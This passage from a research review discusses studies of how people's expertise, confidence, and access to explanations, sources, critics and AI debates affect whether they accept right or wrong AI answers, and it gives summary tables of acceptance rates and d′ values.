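Stronger players also seemed to match their trust to the AI's reliability more closely. Gor and colleagues report a calibration gap of 8% for high-skill players and 22% for low-skill ones. But a team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using AI, and teams of middling ability had the best balance between accepting good answers and rejecting bad ones. One strong team relied on the AI too little, and one weak team too much. There were only nine teams, so a single unusual one could change the pattern.

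The study is also one of the few to show how experienced people choose between AI answers. A researcher watched recordings of the games and noted why teams revised their answers. The table covers 307 revisions in which at least one of the available answers was right. It excludes revisions in which teams simply adopted an answer that both AIs had given, as well as the few choices that teams based on an AI's reputation.

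| Main reason for the choice | Share of choices | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Their own knowledge | 75.2% | 90.9% |
| An AI's explanation | 9.8% | 83.3% |
| No clear reason | 7.2% | 50.0% |
| An AI's confidence score | 3.6% | 54.5% |

So these players mostly tested the answers against what they knew, as the argument that experts benefit more predicts. They were also usually right when they relied on an explanation, though they did so only about 30 times. These figures don't show that knowledge is a better guide than explanations, since players probably turned to explanations when they knew less.

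Even experienced players seemed to respond to superficial features: they tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks or shared words with the question. GPT-4o's ratings of how coherent the reasoning was were a good predictor of whether the AI was right but a poor predictor of which explanation players chose.

### Knowing more or feeling surer?

People who feel sure of an answer may resist correction, whether or not they know the subject well. When quiz teams were wrong but confident, they failed to adopt a right answer from an AI 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% when they were unsure. The failure rate was highest, at 20 of 31 cases, when one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and another gave the right one.

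In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how people's opinion of their own expertise affects their use of advice. They gave 455 people eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. People made a choice, read an AI's recommendation and explanation, and could then change their mind. The researchers classed 115 people as experts based only on how highly they rated their own financial skill.

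Each decision had two good options, and the AI always recommended one of them. For the last two decisions, it recommended something other than the person's first choice. One group had received advice on every earlier decision, while the AI had withheld advice from the other group on two of them.

| Accepted the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions | Self-rated experts | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
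| Advice on every decision | 38.2% | 73.4% |
| Advice withheld twice | 53.3% | 68.1% |

With constant advice, the self-rated experts accepted recommendations about half as often as everyone else. Rejecting advice was harmless when their first choice was already good, but they also rejected advice that would have corrected a mistake. Early in the session, those who went on to get constant advice accepted 57% of these corrections. Later they accepted 41%, compared with 67% among self-rated experts for whom the AI had withheld some advice. These figures come from only 182 decisions.

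Withholding advice affected self-rated experts differently from everyone else (p = 0.016). Wolczynski and colleagues found no such difference when they instead measured expertise by how often people's first choices were right. People's belief in their own skill therefore seems to have mattered more here than their actual skill, which is a reason for caution about any study that identifies experts by asking people how much they know.

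The researchers suggest that confident people find it tiring to keep comparing the AI's advice with their own view. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice (2.14 out of 5, compared with 2.64). But the paper estimates that this reduction in effort accounted for only 2.3 points of the 15.1-percentage-point rise in their acceptance of advice, leaving most of the rise unexplained. If effort does make confident people less receptive, a long explanation with every answer might have the same effect. The experiment couldn't test that, because every recommendation came with an explanation.

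### Which differences come from the reasoning?

Most of these results are differences between groups of people. Non-tutors accepted more wrong verdicts than tutors even when they saw no reasons. All the advice in the quiz and finance studies came with an explanation, and the trial in Pakistan varied only whether the advice contained errors, so none of these three can show whether reasoning helps experts more than novices.

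The table shows how much accuracy changed in the studies that did compare advice with and without an explanation.

| Task | Experts | Less expert group |
|---|---|---|
| Judging praise, written reasons | +2.3 points | +0.6 points |
| Reading X-rays, arrows, correct advice only | +3.4 points | +5.7 points |
| Respiratory failure, heat maps, standard model | +1.5 points | not tested |
| Respiratory failure, heat maps, biased model | +2.3 points | not tested |
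| Reading brain scans, visual explanations | +0.8 points | not tested |

Only the praise and X-ray studies allow a comparison between experts and novices. Experts gained slightly more in one and slightly less in the other, and chance could explain both differences. Only the praise study used written reasoning, and the people it classed as experts knew no more than its novices.

Seeing the reasoning had opposite effects on experts and novices only when expertise meant familiarity with the particular problem. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, reasoning seemed to help people who couldn't solve the problem and to hurt the few who said they already knew the answer, perhaps because a long argument for a wrong answer could change their minds.

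## Do sources, doubts and counter-arguments help where steps alone do not?

Displayed reasoning usually supports the AI's answer, so readers have to find the case against it themselves. Developers can add material that might count against the answer, such as links to sources, a statement of doubt, a criticism or an argument for the opposite conclusion. These additions help if they make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and not just more willing to accept or reject every answer. The best evidence is for sources and quotations, which have helped people accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. The evidence for the other additions is weaker or mixed.

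### Sources and explanations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with links to three web pages, some with both and some with neither. People could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

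The values of d′ and *c* are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative d′ means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible.

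Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points (p = 0.002), multiplying the odds of acceptance by about 1.8. They raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 5 points. The larger rise for right answers could mean that people got slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the paper doesn't list the difference between the two rises as significant.

Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, and that difference was significant (p = 0.002). Adding sources to an explanation also helped with both right and wrong answers, though by less. A developer who already shows explanations therefore has little to lose by adding good sources. Removing the explanations as well would help only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time, assuming people kept accepting answers at these rates.

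Sources had this effect even though people opened at least one only 22–28% of the time, and 189 of the 308 people never opened any. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, though this was higher than the 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Part of that difference may exist because more careful people are more likely to open sources.

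Links can also reassure people who never open them. Some participants wrote that an answer seemed more credible simply because it had sources. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the results may not apply to a system that cites irrelevant or invented pages.

### Putting the evidence on the same page

People look at evidence far more often when it is easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. They saw an AI system's verdict on each claim, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes they could open to see the documents it had used. They had five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. Most of them (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

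One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. A third saw only the verdict and the certainty restated in a sentence. The d′ values are calculated from the percentages.

| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
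| d′ | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

People opened fewer documents when they had an explanation, so they seem to have used it partly as a substitute for the evidence. Yet their decisions hardly changed. The researchers conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people also have the evidence.

That conclusion is plausible but not well established. All the participants had the evidence, so we can't tell from the experiment whether having it protected them. They also used wrong verdicts 4 points more often when the verdict was explained, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to 12 if we treat the decisions as independent. So the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the 5-point rise that Kim and colleagues observed.

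*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers (Sun, 2026), reports the same experiment, with the same 208 people and percentages, so the two count as one study. The thesis adds that people followed the AI 50% of the time when they said they had used the evidence, and 64% of the time when they had not. This comparison doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones. People who trusted the AI less also used the evidence more, so they might have followed it less even without the evidence.

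*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) includes the missing comparison with people who had no evidence from an AI. Participants checked sentences from responses by Google's Gemini and could search the web. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker had separated the factual claims, searched for evidence, selected quotations, and written its reasoning and a verdict on each claim. This is a decomposition with sources attached, and the researchers showed different parts of it to different groups of about 72 people each.

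The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. Its overall verdict was right for 60.5% of them.

- **People with no AI help** were right 71.3% of the time when the fact-checker was right and 61.5% when it was wrong.
- **People who saw its search results and quotations** were right 79.3% and 64.0% of the time. The first gain was significant (p = 0.009) and the second was not.
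- **People who also saw its reasoning and verdicts** were right 86% of the time when it was right, but did significantly worse than people with no help when it was wrong (p < 0.001).

The quotations raised d′ from 0.85 to 1.18, if we count agreement with the fact-checker's verdict as acceptance even when people couldn't see the verdict. Adding the subanswers made people agree with the fact-checker more often, whether or not it was right, and they were no more accurate overall than people without help. Search results without the selected quotations also made no clear difference, perhaps because people still had to find the relevant passage.

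In a later round, after people from the same pool had practised, those without help had become more accurate and quotations no longer improved accuracy (p = 0.647). The full display, which included the fact-checker's confidence, now made people less accurate than having no help (p = 0.004). Quotations may help mainly people who haven't yet learned to find good evidence themselves.

### Visible faults and stated doubts

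The reasoning an AI shows sometimes contains evidence against its own conclusion. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half.

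People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't (p = 0.002). Without an explanation, they accepted about 73% of wrong answers. Contradictions therefore seem to have cancelled the explanations' persuasive effect, with little sign of a further benefit. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so we can't tell whether contradictions would also have led people to reject right answers.

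Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, asked 68 people to accept or reject an AI's answers to six factual questions. For half of the questions, the researchers added a flaw to the reasoning but did not change the answer. For example, the AI correctly answered that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but its reasoning began with the false claim that Miami is in California.

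People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. Anyone who rejected the Miami answer because of the mistake about California rejected a correct answer, and this experiment can't show how often noticing a flaw would stop people from accepting a wrong one.

The reasoning also ended with a confident sentence, a doubtful sentence or neither. People accepted 96% of answers after a confident sentence, 84% after a doubtful one and 91% after neither. The researchers paired each ending with sound and flawed reasoning equally often, so the ending did not indicate whether the reasoning was sound. In *Show me the evidence*, people likewise used 62.6% of high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of low-certainty ones, although half of the verdicts at each level were wrong.

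A real AI system's doubts would be more informative if it expressed them mostly when it was wrong. Suppose it expresses doubt about half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, and sounds confident about the rest. If people accepted confident and doubtful answers at the rates Sun and colleagues found, they would accept 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. Even fairly reliable doubts make little difference if people still accept most doubtful answers.

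Sun and colleagues also varied how the reasoning appeared. People accepted 89% of answers when they saw it immediately, 95% when it appeared after a short delay and 88% when they had to press a button to see it. The differences were not significant, but with only 22 or 23 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a difference of ten percentage points or more.

Some warnings may be easier to act on than others. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people hardly reacted when the AI's partial verdicts disagreed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people judged whether an AI's writing plans and drafts contained errors. They were most accurate with a prompt called "Assumptions" and least accurate with one called "WhatIf", which did worse than no prompt. Readers have something definite to check when they are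 given an assumption, but after a hypothetical question they may only look for problems that aren't there.

### What can a critic add?

A good criticism identifies a particular step and describes what is wrong with it, so the reader doesn't have to search the whole answer.

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries, and people who saw its criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained CriticGPT to find bugs in AI-written code. People preferred AI-written criticisms to human-written ones in 63% of cases where the bug had occurred naturally. The AI critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that people working with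 it performed no better than it did alone.

Finding more flaws is useful only if people can also dismiss false criticisms. Suppose that, in the earlier model of a 12-step answer, a critic names one step as flawed in every answer, including sound ones. When an answer is flawed, the critic names the right step 70% of the time. The reader spends 30 seconds checking only the step the critic named, and recognises a real flaw 80% of the time.

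| False criticisms the reader believes | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | Correct judgments if 90 in 100 answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 57% | 3% | 2.05 | 93 |
| 20% | 62% | 20% | 1.15 | 78 |
| 40% | 68% | 40% | 0.72 | 61 |

In the same model, a reader who inspected six steps at random in three minutes had a d′ (a measure of how well they tell right answers from wrong ones) of 0.96. A reader who rarely believes false criticisms has a much higher d′ after only 30 seconds. A reader who believes 40% of them has a lower d′, despite rejecting more wrong answers than anyone else in the table. A study that counted only the wrong answers people caught would therefore rank these readers in the reverse order of their ability.

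It is unclear which row is closest to real readers. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts disputed 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct assessments. If readers missed false criticisms as often as these experts missed errors, they would believe more than half of the false criticisms. But a claim that a certain step is wrong may be easier to test than an assessment of a video.

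A critic could avoid many false alarms by raising doubts only about unsound answers, but it would have to identify which answers those were. A model instructed to always give reasons for doubt, as in the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested, has to give them even when the answer is sound.

### Does it help to hear both sides?

In a debate, each side has an incentive to point out the other's mistakes. Khan and colleagues tested this with human judges in 2024, using questions about stories that the AI debaters could read and the judges could not. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

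The debaters could quote from the story, so the judges got evidence as well as arguments. This may explain much of the difference from the reading experiments by Parrish and colleagues, where people could open the passage themselves and did no better with arguments and quotations than with quotations alone.

In a newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), neither side had a hidden text. It included five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. People chose which of two statements was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, other people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one statement, whether or not it was true.

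| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after debate was significant (p = 0.028), but the 57.6% of people who were right afterwards is not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people being right before the debate and 53 after it. Debate seems to have helped people abandon false beliefs, but there is less evidence that it helped them identify the truth.

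The advantage over a single adviser is uncertain too. The two groups began ten points apart, and their final scores differed by about 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to 24. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy on those, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance (p = 1.0). Their best result with people came from a weighted vote of several judges, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

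In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people also judged factual claims more accurately after a debate (70.1% correct) than after advice from one side.

Debate can easily beat a single adviser of this kind, because half the time the adviser argues for something false and nobody replies. Jain and colleagues instead compared debate with having no AI help. One of their groups saw two complete fact-checks of each sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These people did no better than people without help when the fact-checker's own verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong. Showing both sides removed both the harm and the benefit of showing only one. The researchers suggest that people may have ignored the two conflicting arguments.

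An alternative answer can help even without an argument for it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They were much more accurate than unaided people when the AI was right, and about as accurate when it was wrong. The researchers describe this as overreliance, because people gained nothing on the questions where the AI most needed correcting. As a test of whether people can tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, it is a modest success, since they accepted more right answers without becoming less accurate on the AI's mistakes.

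### Which additions improve discrimination?

Three of the studies allow a direct comparison because they report results separately for right and wrong answers and compare people with and without the addition. The table shows the change in acceptance, in percentage points. In the study by Jain and colleagues, acceptance again means agreeing with the fact-checker's verdict, which these participants didn't see.

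| Addition | Compared with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | Answer only | +11.0 | +4.6 |
| Sources (Kim and colleagues) | Answer only | +6.2 | −10.0 |
| Sources (Kim and colleagues) | Explanation only | +1.7 | −5.9 |
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | No AI help | +8.0 | −2.5 |
| Explanation of verdict (*Show me the evidence*) | Evidence without explanation | +3.3 | +4.0 |
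| Explanation of uncertainty (*Show me the evidence*) | Evidence without explanation | −1.4 | −3.4 |

Acceptance of right and wrong answers moved in opposite directions only when people received sources or quotations. Explaining the verdict made people slightly more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, and explaining the uncertainty made them slightly less likely to accept either, though neither change was significant.

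One likely reason sources help is that someone other than the AI wrote them. A model that has reached a wrong answer tends to write reasoning that supports it, but it can't change the population figure for Brazil on a web page. Even readers who don't know the subject can then see that the answer conflicts with the source.

Links and quotations have different weaknesses. In the airline example, quoting each fare would confirm the AI's subanswers but leave out the suitcase fee, because the AI chooses what to quote. The airline's own page might show the fee a few lines below the fare, but only to a reader who opened the link and kept reading. No experiment here compares links with quotations when the AI's mistake is an omission.
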